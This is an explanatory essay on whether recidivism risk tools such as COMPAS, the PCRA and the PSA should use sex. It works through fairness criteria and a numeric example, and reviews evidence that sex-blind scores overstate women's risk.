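# When using a protected attribute helps the protected group: sex in recidivism prediction and the trade-offs between fairness criteria

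## What does it mean for a prediction to use a protected attribute?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. One common fairness rule forbids decisions from depending on the attribute at all, so an employer, lender or judge should reach the same result whether the person is a man or a woman. When a decision relies on a statistical prediction, this rule can harm the people it is meant to protect. The standard example comes from American criminal justice.

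Officials in Broward County, Florida, have used a program called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely an arrested person is to reoffend. The county's version does not adjust for sex, so a man and a woman with the same record and the same interview answers get the same score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that women reoffended less often than men with the same score. Among people who scored seven, under half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who detains everyone with a score of seven or above will therefore jail some women whose scores overstate their risk.

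### How a risk score works

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome. In criminal justice the outcome is usually recidivism, or reoffending. Nobody observes every crime, so researchers generally count new arrests within a fixed period, such as two or three years.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS in 1998, explains the scoring in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The general recidivism scale predicts a new misdemeanor or felony within two years, mainly from criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The violent recidivism scale is a weighted sum of a person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work and schooling. Each weight reflects how strongly the item was associated with later violent offending in Northpointe's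 data. Age accounts for a good deal of the score. In the guide's hypothetical case, a 51-year-old man with five arrests for assault, weapons and similar offenses, the first at 33, scores three out of ten. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score eight.

The scores from one to ten are deciles, which rank a person against a comparison group of other offenders. A seven means that the person looks riskier than about 60% of that group, not that they have a 70% chance of arrest. Northpointe labels scores of one to four low, five to seven medium and eight to ten high.

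*Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) describes how Broward used these scores. In about twenty minutes, sheriff's office staff interviewed a person in jail, checked their records, and produced three scores, for violence, recidivism and failure to appear in court. People with a combined score of five or less had to report in person every other month and phone in weekly. People with a score of six or seven had to report monthly and phone in twice a week. For scores of eight or above, the protocol recommended electronic monitoring. The judge at the first hearing also received the scores, but Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much he relied on them.

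Cut-offs like these turn an estimate into a decision. The simplest version is a threshold rule, which treats everyone whose estimated risk is above one fixed level the same way. Where to set that level is a question of values that data can't settle. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of someone who thinks preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a person does harm. That person should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime.

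The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used bail tool, doesn't require an interview. It uses nine factors, all related to age, the current charge or the person's record, and neither sex nor race is among them. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the organization that supports the tool's users, explains that each factor carries points, which convert into two scores from one to six (for missing court and for a new arrest) plus a warning flag for violence. A locally written table then matches the scores to conditions of release. According to *Public Safety Assessment*, published by the tool's developer, Arnold Ventures, researchers picked the factors after analyzing 750,000 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions.

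Risk scores are used for more than bail. By 2016, judges in nine states were receiving them at sentencing, according to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organization ProPublica. The Michigan Department of Corrections has a manual for this, *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). Probation officers use scores to decide how closely to supervise people, and prisons and parole agencies use them to plan treatment and release. These differences matter because wrongly labeling someone high risk looks unfair if the result is jail, but much less so if the result is a place in a helpful program, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out.

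### The terms of the dispute

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. If police rearrest 30 of every 100 women released and 45 of every 100 men, the base rates are 30% and 45%. Part of this gap may come from differences in the score's other inputs, such as men's longer records. The remaining group difference is the difference in risk between men and women who are alike on those inputs, and it causes the problem in Broward. A sex-blind score is computed without the person's sex, so unlike a sex-aware score, it cannot account for this difference directly.

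Anti-classification is the rule that two people who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same decision. If a man and a woman are both charged with burglary, both 24, both with two prior convictions, and alike in everything else on record, the court must release both or detain both.

People can evade this rule with a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about the protected attribute. Until the 1960s, American officials used literacy tests, which didn't mention race, to keep Black citizens from voting. Some researchers would therefore ban proxies too. But Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every input in common use is at least partly correlated with race or sex, including some that most people consider legitimate, like education in hiring. There is no agreed point at which a correlated input becomes a proxy.

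Scores are calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same observed outcome rate in every group. For example, if 10% of the white applicants with a certain credit score default on their loans, 10% of the Black applicants with that score should too. Broward County's COMPAS scores are not calibrated across men and women. But even calibrated scores can be used unfairly. A bank could score applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

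Error-rate parity requires that false positive rates, false negative rates or both be equal across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend that were flagged as high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people who did reoffend that were rated low risk. Angwin and colleagues examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and reported that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, which is an appeal to calibration. The same Broward County scores pass a calibration test for race but fail one for sex.

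All these comparisons treat the recorded outcome as if it were the outcome of interest, which can be misleading. Label bias is a gap between the recorded outcome (an arrest) and the outcome of interest (a crime) that differs by group. If police arrest Black drug users more often than white drug users who do the same things, a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk that Black people commit crimes, even if it predicts arrests well.

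### Why people want to forbid the attribute

The first reason is that, for much of American history, governments openly sorted people by race and sex to keep some of them down. Segregated schools are the usual example, and legal scholars find two wrongs in them. The state classified children by race, and it marked Black children as inferior. Anti-classification addresses the first wrong. A rival principle, anti-subordination, addresses the second and prohibits practices that hold a disadvantaged group down. Segregation violates both principles, but they can conflict when ignoring a characteristic leaves the disadvantaged group worse off.

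A second reason is stigma. In 1997 a Texas jury was deciding whether to sentence Duane Buck, a Black man who had murdered two people, to death. State law required proof that he would be dangerous in future. A psychologist called by Buck's own lawyers told the jury that race was one of the factors associated with future danger. The Supreme Court granted Buck relief twenty years later, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such evidence appealed to "a particularly noxious strain of racial prejudice" (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court, citing racial bias, reopens the case*, 2017). An official statement that ties a group to violence harms the group's other members as well as the defendant, because it confirms a belief they all have to live with.

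Roberts also gave the best-known version of a third reason, that people should answer for their conduct. "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are," he wrote, as quoted in The New York Times. The decision concerned race, but he objected to punishment based on "an immutable characteristic", which describes sex equally well. Sex also came up at the trial. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Federal Court Rejects Duane Buck Racial Bias Appeal* quotes the prosecutor asking the psychologist to confirm that men are more violent than women "because that's just the way it is", and the psychologist said yes.

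That exchange also illustrates a worry that Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) raise about race in medicine in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. Leaving the attribute out may help guard against biological determinism, the belief that differences between groups are fixed by nature. People easily mistake a statistical difference between men and women in one county's arrest records, which describes only that county at that time, for a fact about men in general.

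These reasons seem to me to differ in strength once a risk score is already in use.

The argument that people should be judged by their conduct is the hardest to reconcile with risk scores of any kind. Eric Holder, then the US Attorney General, warned in 2014 that the scores might undermine "individualized and equal justice". But every such score works by comparing a person with similar people, and Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* states that its scales identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual. People choose neither their age nor their sex, yet COMPAS gives age great weight and the PSA also counts it. Anyone who wants to keep age and drop sex needs another reason, such as history or stigma. New York has been more consistent, since its rules, according to the guide, bar pretrial tools from using age, gender or marital status.

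Using sex in a score also does not require ill will towards men. Economists call the practice statistical discrimination, as when a car insurer charges men more because they have more accidents. The essay *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* distinguishes it from ordinary discrimination because it need not involve objectionable attitudes or false beliefs. That difference does not settle whether the practice is acceptable.

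### Auditing, training and scoring

"Using" an attribute can mean at least three things, and the objections above do not apply equally to all of them.

Auditing a finished tool means comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, separately for men and women. The auditor needs to know each person's sex, but the audit doesn't change anyone's score. A handout on the California courts' website, *The Public Safety Assessment*, calls the PSA "race- and gender-neutral", and the tool uses neither attribute in scoring. But APPR's *PSA Research* explains that validation studies examine how accurately the tool predicts outcomes for race and gender subgroups, and DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues carried out such a study. The Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* notes that many techniques for finding bias need the attribute in the data. If Broward's records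 had omitted sex, the county's women would have had the same inflated scores, but nobody could have shown that the scores were inflated.

Training sets the model's weights by fitting them to past cases. A developer can include sex at this stage and still produce a sex-blind score. Suppose men in the data are more often unemployed and, for other reasons, more often rearrested. If the model is trained without sex, the weight on unemployment may reflect some of the male-female difference in rearrest. Including sex during training helps prevent this, and the developer can then score everyone as though they were the same sex.

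At the scoring stage, when the program produces a number for a particular person, a sex-aware tool needs to know that person's sex. It may add or subtract points for sex, apply separate models to men and women, or change only the comparison group. Changing the comparison group was the default in Northpointe's 2012 guide, where the software ranked a woman against other women. This method does not solve the Broward problem and could make it worse. If women tend to have lower raw scores than men, a woman will get a higher decile when the software compares her with women than with everyone. A judge wants to know her chance of arrest, which her rank among women does not measure.

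Anti-classification, as defined above, restricts only scoring and the decisions that follow from it. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is so clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about a hiring program that has no data on sex but learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. They argue that if being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in our society, the program is not really unaware of sex. This is a serious problem for the view that deleting a column from the data makes a tool neutral. It does less to explain Broward, where the problem is that the permitted inputs, whatever they reveal about sex, did not bring women's scores into line with their actual rate of reoffending.

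A ban on using race would have helped Duane Buck, because his jury would never have heard the claim that his race made him dangerous. In Broward, a ban on using sex leaves women with scores that overstate their risk. The question is when banning the use of a protected attribute helps a group and when it harms that group.

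## Why does a score that ignores sex overstate women's risk?

A model without access to sex must give the same score to everyone whose other details match. The most accurate single score is their average risk, and in criminal records most of them are men. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, the men pull the average above the women's rate.

### Where the error comes from

Let x stand for everything the model can see about a person, such as age, charge and prior record. Let m(x) be the risk of a man with those details and w(x) the risk of a woman with the same details. P(man | x) is the share of people with details x who are men, and P(woman | x) is the share who are women. The best sex-blind score is a weighted average:

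blind score = P(man | x) × m(x) + P(woman | x) × w(x)

Comparing this average with each sex's actual risk gives two errors:

overstatement of a woman's risk = P(man | x) × (m(x) − w(x))

understatement of a man's risk = P(woman | x) × (m(x) − w(x))

The same structure appears in college admissions. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) derives a school's estimate of an applicant's skill when the school cannot use group membership. This estimate is a mixture of the ones it would have made for each group.

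The difference in brackets, m(x) − w(x), is the remaining group difference. If men and women with the same details are equally risky, this difference and both errors are zero. Men may still have a higher base rate in that case, because more of them have long records, but the model already accounts for those records. So a gap in base rates doesn't prove that a blind score is wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that where the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction, a developer with enough data could train a model on white men alone and it would work for everybody.

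When the attribute improves prediction beyond what the other inputs provide, better engineering can't remove the error that comes from ignoring it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, compare a blind score with the best possible score that uses the group, and split the blind score's extra squared error into three parts. A developer can shrink the two parts that come from having too little data and using too simple a model. The third part is the variation in risk between groups among people with the same inputs, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it unless the inputs change.

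Choosing a different number doesn't help either. For any single score between w(x) and m(x), the overstatement of the woman's risk and the understatement of the man's add up to the whole remaining group difference. A developer who scored everyone as though they were women would get the women's risk right but understate the men's by that whole difference.

The weighted average produces a larger error per person for whichever sex is rarer among people with details x. If six of every seven people with a certain record are men, the error in a woman's score is six times the error in a man's. The women's total overstatement equals the men's total understatement, so the score looks right on average, but the women's total is spread over fewer people. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove is also weaker for small groups. Other things equal, its upper limit on a group's average calibration error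 is twice as high for a group a quarter of the size.

Something similar happens with reweighting, which changes how much each training case counts so that group and outcome are unrelated in the data. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) explains that in a logistic regression that includes group membership, this amounts to moving each group's predictions towards the overall rate. The larger group dominates that rate, so its predictions barely move. In the experiments, predictions for the group with the higher base rate fell by 0.26 when it was the minority, by 0.16 to 0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and by 0.07 when it was the majority, measured in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its inputs. The smaller group therefore has the larger error, which understates its risk if it is the riskier group, as in the first case, and overstates it if it is the less risky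 one.

### A thousand defendants

Suppose a county arrests 800 men and 200 women, and the court knows only each person's sex and whether their prior record is low, medium or high. The numbers in this example are invented, and "risk" means the chance of a new arrest.

| Prior record | Men | Men's risk | Women | Women's risk | Blind score | Too high for women by | Too low for men by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
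| Low | 240 | 25% | 100 | 15% | 22.1% | 7.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Medium | 320 | 50% | 60 | 25% | 46.1% | 21.1 points | 3.9 points |
| High | 240 | 70% | 40 | 40% | 65.7% | 25.7 points | 4.3 points |

In the high band, police will rearrest 168 of the 240 men and 16 of the 40 women, or 184 of 280 people. A score that ignores sex therefore gives everyone in the band a 65.7% risk of rearrest. This is accurate for the band as a whole, but it predicts about 26 rearrests among the women when there will be 16, and about 158 among the men when there will be 168.

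Across all three bands, the blind score overstates women's risk by an average of 15 points and understates men's by 3.7. The error for women is about four times as large because there are four times as many men.

The base rates are 48.5% for men and 23% for women, a gap of 25.5 points. Part of the gap exists because fewer women have long records. If every woman had the same risk as a man with her record, the women's base rate would be 41.5%, so the difference in records accounts for 7 points, and it causes no error in the blind score. The other 18.5 points are the difference in risk between men and women with the same record, averaged over the women. All of the blind score's errors come from this difference.

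Suppose the court detains everyone whose estimated risk is at least 55%. With the blind score, it detains all 280 people in the high band, including 40 women whose actual risk is 40%, and releases the 320 men in the medium band, whose actual risk is 50%. The court is jailing women while releasing higher-risk men, although it believes it is applying one standard to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this as subjecting women to a stricter risk standard than men. With a sex-aware score, the court detains only the 240 men in the high band.

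The error affects a decision only when it moves someone across the threshold. If the court's threshold were 10%, it would detain all 1,000 people with either score. If the threshold were 48%, a court using the blind score would release the medium-band men, because their estimated risk is 46.1%. Switching to the sex-aware score would lead it to release the 40 high-band women but detain 320 more men. Knowing a person's sex makes decisions more accurate, but at some thresholds it also puts more people in jail.

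In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel prove a general result. If a protected attribute adds predictive value, and people's estimated risks are spread around the threshold, no rule that ignores the attribute can make the best decisions overall. The theorem doesn't quantify the loss from ignoring the attribute, and they note that it is sometimes smaller than one might expect.

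### Keeping public safety the same

If the court releases the 40 women, each with a 40% risk, it should expect 16 of them to reoffend, counting each new arrest as one offence. A critic could object that using the sex-aware score simply trades more crime for the women's freedom.

The court can meet this objection by detaining more men. In the medium band, 32 men at 50% risk account for 16 expected offences, the same number as the 40 women. If the court releases those women and detains the 32 men instead, it still prevents 184 expected offences but jails 272 people rather than 280.

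This works because the blind rule detained people at 40% risk while releasing others at 50%. Four of the men account for as many expected offences as five of the women, so detaining four men instead of five women frees a place. Alternatively, the court could fill all 280 places by detaining 40 medium-band men instead of 32, which would prevent 188 expected offences instead of 184. The example supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's claim about Broward County that a rule that used sex could detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same public safety benefits.

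The improvement raises the number of men in jail from 240 to 272, although the additional 32 men's behavior hasn't changed. The court must also choose those 32 from 320 men whose records look identical, either by lottery or by using some detail that the example leaves out.

These men also fall below the court's 55% threshold. That threshold implies that if preventing an offence does 100 units of good, detaining a person does 55 units of harm. The blind rule prevents 184 expected offences and detains 280 people, for a net benefit of 3,000. Exchanging the 40 women for 32 men raises the net benefit to 3,440. Releasing the women and detaining nobody in their place raises it to 3,600. The exchange shows that the blind rule wastes jail places, but by the court's own values the best policy is to release the women and accept the 16 extra offences.

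Label bias could make this calculation wrong. If police were less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same conduct, releasing the 40 women would lead to more than 16 offences, and detaining 32 men might not prevent as many.

### Why proxies recover only part of the information

Proxies for sex can reduce a blind model's error. The model overstates a woman's risk by P(man | x), the probability that someone with her inputs x is a man, times the difference in risk between men and women with those inputs. The overstatement therefore shrinks as her inputs make it less likely that she is a man. If the inputs revealed everyone's sex with certainty, the blind score would match the sex-aware one.

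Real inputs rarely come close to that. Suppose the score for the high band also uses whether someone has worked in a certain occupation, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the band have. Suppose too that the job is connected with reoffending only through sex.

The group with the job history then contains 32 women and 48 men, and its blind score is 58%. The group without it contains 8 women and 192 men, and its blind score is 68.8%. The average overstatement for women falls from 25.7 points to 20.2, so a fairly strong clue removes only about a fifth of the error. Every woman in the band still scores above the 55% threshold, so none of them goes free. The 48 men who have done the job now receive scores 12 points below their actual risk, compared with 4.3 points before.

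A stronger proxy would change some decisions, but some would still be wrong. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men had done the job, the people with it would be 36 women and 24 men, with a score of 52%. The court would release all 60. Most of the women would benefit, but so would 24 men whose actual risk is 70%, and the 4 women without the job history would stay in jail. A proxy is a poor substitute for sex itself because it lowers the score of anyone who resembles a typical woman, including men.

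*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) describes the same continuum in a related problem, where a model must make fair predictions across groups and receives a noisy guess at the protected attribute. The model is equivalent to one without access to the attribute when the guess adds no information beyond the other inputs, and to one with full access when the guess is always right.

Leaving out a group attribute can do almost no harm if the other inputs are rich enough. Liu and colleagues tested this on census-style records of 48,842 people, using inputs such as education, type of work and weekly hours to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they left out the group attribute, the scores were only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' margins of error still overlapped at every score level. They conclude that ordinary training produces calibrated scores if the model is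 flexible, the data are plentiful and the inputs roughly predict the attribute. A short list of prior arrests seems much less likely to roughly predict someone's sex than a detailed description of their working life.

A new input could also help by capturing whatever makes women less likely to reoffend than men with the same record. It would reduce m(x) − w(x) itself, without needing to reveal anyone's sex. This would be the most attractive solution if someone could find such an input. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) consider this option for loan models that overstate women's risk of default. They warn that nobody knows what the missing factors are or how feasible it would be to collect them.

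### Why a good ranking can hide the error

Developers often judge a risk score by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". In recidivism prediction, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A score that ranks people no better than chance has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 100%.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer cut every score in half, the AUC would stay the same, although the scores would badly understate everyone's risk. Calibration measures whether the scores match actual reoffending rates, such as whether 40 of every 100 people with a score of 40% reoffend.

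In the example, the blind score gives women in the three bands 22%, 46% and 66%, and the sex-aware score gives them 15%, 25% and 40%. Both scores rank the women in the same order, so both have the same AUC among women, about 64% if ties count as half. Among men, the AUC is about 69% with either score. The AUC within each sex therefore doesn't distinguish the two scores, even though the sex-aware score is exactly right and the blind score overstates women's risk by an average of 15 points.

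The difference between the two scores is a little clearer when they are tested on everyone together, because the sex-aware score also ranks women correctly against men. The AUC rises from 69% to just under 72%. The average squared error, another common measure of accuracy, falls only from 0.216 to 0.209. The drop is small because the large errors are for women, who are a fifth of the population, while the errors for men are small.

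Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found the same pattern in a study of 14,310 federal offenders, which Palo Alto University summarizes in *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. They examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which omits sex but includes items that may be correlated with it, such as a history of violence. The tool strongly predicted new arrests for both sexes, and the relationship between score and rearrest did not depend on sex. But the probability attached to each score was calculated from men and women together, and it was too high for women.

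Coots and colleagues found something similar when they built two models to predict default on about 80,000 personal loans. The model without race or sex had an AUC of 66.5%, and the model with both had 66.7%, well within the margin of error. Yet the first model slightly overstated women's risk, while the second was calibrated for both men and women. A lender who compared only the AUCs would reasonably conclude that race and sex weren't worth including.

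Models that don't leave out an attribute can have this problem too. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Their AUCs were similar, ranging from 81% to 84%, but one model overestimated the risk for some patients and another underestimated it. *Calibration*, a paper about medical prediction models, cites systematic reviews showing that researchers check calibration far less often than how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't.

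Sometimes only the ranking matters. A women's prison with 40 places in a treatment program for the women most likely to reoffend would choose the same women with the blind score from the example as with the sex-aware one. A bail judge with a 55% threshold also needs to know the level of risk. The 40 highest-ranked women have a 40% risk, which is below the threshold, so the judge should release them.

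## How far do real sex-blind tools overstate women's risk?

Research on two American tools found that they overstate risk by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points for women with moderate or high scores. A third tool, the PSA, accurately predicts the risk of any new arrest for both sexes in Kentucky, and overstates women's risk only for violent arrests. All of these results are based on arrests or criminal charges, so they depend on whether police treat men and women alike.

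### COMPAS in Broward County

ProPublica reporters collected the Broward data, which several researchers have since reused. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them with court records by name and date of birth. The reporters counted a person as reoffending if police booked them into jail for a new crime within two years. They did not count traffic tickets, arrests for missing court or charges for older crimes.

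Among people rated high risk (scores of eight to ten), 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and that this two-point difference persisted across the scale. *Fairness by Gender*, a lesson in Allen Downey's online course *Elements of Data Science*, puts the difference at one to two points. Two points can change how Broward County treats someone, because one of the cutoffs in its supervision protocol fell between five and six.

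The error in a woman's score is somewhat smaller than the gap between the sexes, and can be calculated from the counts in Elements of Data Science. They cover 7,214 people, 19% of them women. Of everyone with a score of five or more, 61% faced a new charge within two years, compared with 51% of the women. Applying the overall rate to everyone would overstate a woman's risk by 10 percentage points and understate a man's by 2. For scores of four or less, the errors are 7 points and 2. Applying the overall rates to all 1,395 women would predict that about 613 faced a new charge, but 498 did.

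COMPAS also gave women scores nearly as high as men's. About 42% of the women and 47% of the men scored five or more. If the women in each band (below five, and five or more) had reoffended at the same rate as the men in that band, 46% of them would have faced a new charge, close to the men's 47%. The women's actual rate was 36%. So nearly all of the gap in base rates is a group difference that the scores don't capture.

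ProPublica found a similar result by comparing the scores of men and women who had the same later outcome. Among people of the same race and age group, with the same number of prior offenses and the same level of charge, women were 19.4% more likely to receive a medium or high score. This isn't separate evidence, because it would be expected if women reoffend less often at every score. A woman who reoffends would then tend to have had a higher score than a man who does, and the same holds for those who don't reoffend.

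As in the invented example, the AUC gives no sign of the error. It was 71% for men and 69% for women.

Melissa Hamilton of the University of Surrey studied 6,172 people from the same data and also concluded that COMPAS overpredicts women's reoffending. Research Outreach's *Justice served?* (2019) describes her results. The gap was much wider on the separate violence scale, where 25% of the women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 52% of the men.

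The wider gap is surprising because the violence scale already tends to rate women lower. In ProPublica's analysis, a woman's odds of a medium or high violence score were about half those of a man with a similar record and the same later outcome. This may be because the scale gives weight to a history of violence, but the scores evidently still overstate women's risk. The 25% figure is probably imprecise because ProPublica's violence sample contained only 652 violent reoffenders of both sexes, and few of them can have been women with high scores.

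Hamilton attributes the error partly to training data that came mostly from men, which fits the weighted average in the previous section. She also points to missing factors that matter more for women, such as trauma, past sexual victimization, unstable relationships and parental stress. Adding these factors might improve the ranking among women but still leave their scores too high on average. If trauma makes reoffending more likely, a model that includes it will raise the scores of women who have suffered it.

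These four analyses all describe the same people, so they aren't independent confirmations, and they share any faults in the data. The reporters checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found wrong matches in 3.75%. Most of these mistakes should affect both sexes, but matching by name could miss the later arrest of a woman who had married and changed her surname. Over two years, that seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 12-point gap in base rates.

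### The PCRA and people on federal supervision

The second body of evidence comes from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers complete when someone begins probation or supervised release. Officers use it to decide who needs intensive services and what those services should address, but federal courts do not use it for sentencing.

Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp studied 14,310 cases and found that men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one, according to Palo Alto University's summary. They had expected to find little evidence of bias by sex. For people with scores of 10 to 12, classed as moderate risk, the chance of a new arrest was 37% for women and 52% for men.

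The size of the error again depends on the mix of men and women. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) describes a larger study of people on federal supervision, with 81,881 men and 14,519 women. If the moderate band has the same mix, the combined figure is just under 50%, which overstates a woman's risk by about 13 percentage points and understates a man's by about 2.

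As in Broward, women's scores were only slightly lower than men's on average, and the two distributions overlapped by 87%. Men's longer criminal histories accounted for the whole difference. An earlier study had found that a given PCRA score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white offenders, so the tool isn't miscalibrated for groups in general.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts accepts the result for women in the body of its compendium, but in the overall conclusions it calls the PCRA race neutral and does not mention sex.

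The compendium also reports that the PCRA, which counts age as a risk factor, overestimated rearrest among people over 40 and underestimated it among those 25 and under. A tool can therefore use an attribute and still give it too little weight. Similarly, adding sex to a tool that overstates women's risk may not remove the overstatement, depending on how the developer includes it. Skeem and her colleagues say it is unclear whether tools that include sex overpredict less than tools that leave it out.

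They were also surprised by how few tools had been tested this way. The most studied alternative is the LSI-R, a commercial tool that also omits sex. A meta-analysis found that it predicts about equally well for men and women, but it could rank both equally well and still overstate women's risk. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* (2025) uses 45,535 Quebec assessments from a related tool, the LS/CMI, to document which offenders the standard scoring misclassifies, with particular attention to age and sex. The problem seems to be common among young people. *Comparing Meters to Yards*, which covers 241,596 of them in ten states, reports that tools frequently place girls in too high a risk category.

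### The PSA, where most of the error disappears

The strongest contrary evidence concerns the PSA, the bail tool. In *The Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues examined 164,597 people whom Kentucky courts released before trial, nearly 70% of them men. Police arrested 11.1% of the men and 9.7% of the women for a new crime while their cases were pending, usually for no more than six to nine months. The figures for violent crime were 1.3% and 0.7%.

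The tool's warning flag for violence is based on a third six-point scale and appears at scores of five and six. The table gives the share of people at each score who were arrested.

| Score | Any new arrest, women | Any new arrest, men | Violent arrest, women | Violent arrest, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 6.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
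| 4 | 14.8% | 15.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 19.7% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 24.5% | 26.6% | 2.2% | 4.0% |

Men and women with the same score had almost the same rate of any new arrest, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Women were arrested slightly less often overall because they had slightly lower scores, so this gap in base rates is harmless. Men and women missed court at the same rate, 14.8%, and the tool's score for missed court dates worked equally well for both.

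The results for violent arrests look more like the federal results. At the same score, men's odds of a violent arrest were 1.69 times women's. But violent arrests before trial are so rare that the absolute error is tiny. Of the people with a violence flag, police arrested about 2.4% of the women for a violent crime, against 3% of the whole flagged group. An overstatement of 0.6 percentage points would affect very few decisions if judges thought in probabilities, but it could matter more if a judge sees only the flag and takes it to mean that the woman is dangerous.

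In *Where's the Bias*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) again found no evidence of predictive bias by sex in Kentucky when the outcome was any arrest or a missed court date. Their conclusion doesn't extend to violent arrests, despite the phrase "No Evidence of Bias by Sex" in the subtitle.

The result for any arrest also seems to hold outside Kentucky. In *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, DeMichele, Silver and colleagues calculated PSA scores for 26,336 people released in three counties in 2017 and 2018. None of the counties used the tool at the time, so the scores could not have influenced who was released. Across 36 statistical models, the relationship between score and outcome differed significantly by group only once, for Black men. In one county, white women had the highest rate of new arrests of any group, at 21%.

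That study is weaker evidence of accuracy than the Kentucky one. DeMichele and colleagues divided a smaller sample by county, race and sex, and required a very strict significance level (p < .001) because they were making so many comparisons. They could therefore have missed a modest gap, especially for violent arrests. The counties had also volunteered for a pretrial reform project, so they may not be typical.

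They were most concerned with differences in slope, where an extra point on the scale goes with a larger increase in risk for one group than for another. A tool can have no such difference and still overstate every woman's risk by a similar amount, as the PCRA did. The models in the three-county study would also have detected a constant gap if it was large enough, but they showed no significant gap after accounting for the score.

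Kentucky's short follow-up shouldn't make men and women equally likely to be arrested. People released for a few months have little time to reoffend, so a shorter period would shrink the gap in percentage points but shouldn't remove it. If Kentucky's men had been 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested at a score of three, as in the federal study, police would have arrested about 12% of the men and 8% of the women. They arrested 10.9% of each. Chance can't account for the difference, because more than 40,000 people had that score.

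Another possible explanation is that the Kentucky data include only people whom judges released. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotally that some judges discount women's scores. If Kentucky judges do this, they will release some fairly risky women while holding men with the same score. The women in the data would then be riskier than arrested women in general, and the men safer than arrested men in general, which would hide a gap that exists among everyone arrested. Alternatively, arrested women and men may be more alike in Kentucky than elsewhere. The published figures don't separate these possibilities.

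A court can't assume the Broward error applies to its own tool. If a county using the PSA lowered women's scores to match the Broward findings, it could understate their risk of arrest.

### Do women offend less, or do police arrest them less?

Label bias could explain some of these gaps. If police let women go in situations where they would arrest men, women will have lower rearrest rates even if they commit just as many crimes. The sex-blind score could then be right about how often women reoffend, and a sex-aware score that matched the arrest data would understate their risk.

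The size of the gaps gives some idea of how lenient police would have to be toward women to cause them. Suppose that men and women with the same score are equally likely to offend, and that each person who offends does so once. Police would then have to arrest women 22% less often than men for the same conduct to produce the gap among Broward's high-risk defendants, 29% less often to produce the gap in the federal moderate band, and 56% less often to produce the federal gap in violent arrests. If people offend repeatedly, police would have to be even more lenient on each occasion, because a woman who escapes arrest once may not escape the next time.

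A difference of about a fifth is believable, so these figures alone do not rule out that policing explains most of the Broward gap in general reoffending. It is much harder to believe that police overlook more than half of the violent crimes by women for which they would have arrested a man.

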